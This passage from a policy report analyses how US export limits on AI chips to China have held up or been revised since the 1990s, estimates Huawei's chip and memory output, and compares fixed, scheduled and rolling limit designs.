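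If performance doubles every 1.43 years, a 23.6-fold gap equals about six and a half years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap equals about two years and seven months. The H200 decision therefore moved the United States most of the way back to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which it had renounced in 2022.

These gaps are calculated as if nobody smuggles better chips and no company outside the controls sells comparable ones. They also reflect only theoretical peak performance, not memory. The B300 had only twice the H20's memory bandwidth, so the 2023 limits never produced anything close to a 23-fold gap for generating text.

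The researchers doubt that such gaps last long, but they do not say how many years they mean. They cite the history of British textile machinery and argue that controls give the restricted country a strong incentive to develop its own technology. They think investing in research is a better way to keep a lead. A gap that closes after fifteen years would fit their historical argument and still be very useful to a government that expects the next five years to be decisive.

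### Three ways to fail

A limit can fail because ordinary products overtake it, because manufacturers design products just below it, or because the measure omits something that matters. The formula for how long a limit lasts predicts only the first kind of failure. The table's third column gives the time from when each limit took effect to its first important revision. The country quotas are timed from their publication instead.

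| Limit | What went wrong | Time to revision | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer definition of 195 MTOPS, 1991 | Workstations overtook it | 32 months | Loosened |
| Civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS, 1996 | Servers overtook it | 42 months | Loosened |
| Notification limit of 2,000 MTOPS, 1997 | Home computers overtook it | 26 months | Loosened |
| Licence limits of 12,300 to 85,000 MTOPS, 1999 to 2001 | Officials expected servers to overtake them; the measure omitted clusters | 3 to 13 months each | Loosened |
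| Computer limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, 2006 | Ordinary processors were catching up; the measure omitted 16-bit arithmetic | 62 months | Loosened, with a separate rule for AI chips in 2022 |
| Two-part chip test, 2022 | Nvidia slowed the links between chips | 13 months | Tightened |
| TPP and density limits, 2023 | Nvidia designed the H20 below them; the measure omitted memory | 17 months | Tightened by letter, then loosened |
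| Memory limit in the H20 letter, 2025 | Nvidia designed the RTX 6000D below it | 3 months | Loosened |
| Country quotas, January 2025 | Industry and foreign governments objected | 4 months | Withdrawn before taking effect |
| Data-centre limit, November 2026 | Too early to tell | None yet | None yet |

How a limit failed largely determined whether the rules were then loosened or tightened. Exporters lobbied for a higher limit when ordinary products overtook the existing one, because they had to seek permission to export everyday goods. When Nvidia designed a chip just below a limit, its customers were content, but officials and members of Congress complained and wanted stricter rules.

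Two limits, the country quotas and the H20 requirement, ended for political reasons that the scheme does not cover. The government relaxed the H20 requirement before the RTX 6000D could have exposed weaknesses in it. According to The Hill, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the relaxation was part of a wider deal with China on rare earths.

Designing products to fall below the limit is a new problem, probably for financial reasons. Tier 3 countries were a small market for computer makers in the 1990s, and a server maker could comply by selling them the same machine with fewer processors. China, by contrast, brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue, more than enough to justify a special product.

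Limits have taken longest to fix when their measure left something out. Officials can set a new threshold with only a forecast, but to replace a measure they must agree on what the old one missed. MTOPS stayed in force for six years after GAO reported that experts had rejected it, and the 16-bit arithmetic that Nvidia introduced in 2016 did not count towards any American limit until 2022.

In 2002 the State Department told GAO that governments could no longer control fast computers because buyers could link slower ones together. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster of such computers was not comparable to a single fast machine. If the Defense Department was right, the higher limit allowed some countries to buy computers that they had struggled to build for themselves.

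### Are AI chips easier to control than servers were?

An AI chip is a poor candidate for control by most of the tests in the 1995 Stanford study. It is small, keeps its resale value, and is sold through dealers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. That is far more than the few thousand machines that manufacturers in 1995 thought they could track, and far more than the yearly sales of the eight-processor servers that the Clinton administration called uncontrollable.

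Market concentration alone does not show whether a limit will last. American companies and their partners dominated the server market in 1999, but this did little to sustain the limits because buyers could assemble servers from imported parts. Nvidia now has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, but today's controls apply to the processor itself.

The bigger difference is that AI chips are very hard to make. A die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, and leading designs come close to that. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Huawei's chip for 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres. SMIC's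 best process also fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

Memory is an even tighter constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, as follows:

| Chip and source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950 with slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C with stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 430,000 |
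| Ascend 950 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950 with smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 23 million for Nvidia's output, and no more than 6% at the top of the estimate's range. The foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls should run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

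Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the same research, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in both chip performance and total output until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the gap per chip will grow from about five times to seventeen times by 2027, and that Huawei's new chip for 2026 will be weaker than the one before.

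Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but its own totals imply that the 910C is faster, which supports the Council. The 950 performs a thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half the H100's. Epoch AI's total, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, implies that each 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, or about 12,500 TPP. Huawei's chips seem to have become slower once it had to make more of them in China.

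Huawei's reported success in China is compatible with this. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies are set to dominate AI server sales in China. They can do so while making few chips by world standards because Beijing favours domestic suppliers and Nvidia is retreating. But Huawei's figures understate total Chinese production, since Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others are also expanding.

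The amount of hardware a buyer needs has also grown. In the 1990s, one diverted server could run a weapons laboratory's program, so a single leak could defeat the purpose of the control. Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. A few hundred smuggled chips might help a military laboratory with a modest task, but they are too few for a frontier developer.

AI chips are harder to track than the servers of the 1990s, but much easier to keep scarce. Keeping them scarce in China depends on continued control of chipmaking equipment and memory, and on the United States not selling China the chips it lacks. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for export to China. If all of them were of the H200's class and China had let them in, they would have provided at least as much processing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

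### Fixed, scheduled and tied limits

A fixed limit suits Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, and manufacturers can plan for it. It becomes less effective when the restricted country's own chips exceed it. Huawei's Ascend 950 is already well above 4,800 TPP, so a limit at that level no longer denies China a chip better than its own, though it still restricts how many chips China can get.

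Under a scheduled increase, officials would publish limits in advance. The January 2025 quotas included such a schedule for approved companies. A schedule would have spared exporters the wait for Congress in 1999 and 2000, and would leave fewer opportunities to lobby over each increase.

But whoever writes the schedule has to choose a growth rate. A limit would rise about elevenfold in five years at the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, but less than fivefold at Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 36%. Both are careful estimates of the same kind of progress, and an official who chose the wrong one would have a limit 2.4 times too high or too low after five years.

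In 1999 Sandia proposed indexing the limit to a mass-produced chip. This would have removed the need for a forecast and kept ordinary goods free of controls, but the limit would also have risen with the chips on the market, however powerful they became.

Lutnick described a different reference point in July 2025, when he defended H20 sales by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. If that became a rule, the chip China was allowed to buy would improve every time Nvidia released a better one, whether or not China could make anything comparable.

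John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected to this. In the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, he called for a "floating technical benchmark" just above what Chinese companies could already make. He argued that the H20 far surpassed China's own chips at any relevant scale, but China's 910C had about five times the H20's TPP. His argument was stronger on memory, where the H20 was about 25% faster, and on the number of chips available.

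A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) developed the idea into a detailed proposal. Under the proposal, American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China produced "at a commercially relevant scale". The intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production every year, and BIS would reset the limits for TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The same limits would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

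If the limit were set, say, 10% above the Ascend 950, it would now be 8,800 TPP. The H20 would qualify on processing power, and also on memory bandwidth once the faster version of the 950 was in volume production. The H200 would not qualify. But the limit would rise quickly if Huawei keeps to its plans. Epoch AI describes a roadmap in which performance doubles with each generation up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Somala and Bye, writing after Huawei updated the roadmap, put the target at a sevenfold increase over two generations. On those figures, Huawei's best chip would pass 21,000 TPP, BIS's current figure for case-by-case review, between the middle of 2027 and early 2028.

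For that reason, the letter's second part may be more important. It would limit China's total computing power, counting domestic production and American sales but not smuggled chips, to 10% of America's. If the cap applied to one year's output and half of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents stayed in the United States, China's limit would be about 1.15 million. Huawei's production would take up 880,000 of that, leaving room for about 270,000 H200s, less than a third of what BIS approved.

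A rolling limit of this kind has two advantages over the others. It blocks a sale only when the chip would add something China lacks, and a product designed just below the limit does no harm, because the limit is already set at the level the government is willing to allow. But manufacturers would find it hard to plan for, since designing a chip takes longer than the year between assessments.

It also depends on knowing how many AI chips China makes, and published estimates differ widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips on its own in 2025. Epoch AI puts the year's output at 800,000. Much of the difference may come from the foreign dies and memory in Huawei's chips, which the department's figure seems to exclude. BIS would have to decide whether a chip assembled from smuggled parts counts as Chinese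 production, and that decision could change the limit by more than half.
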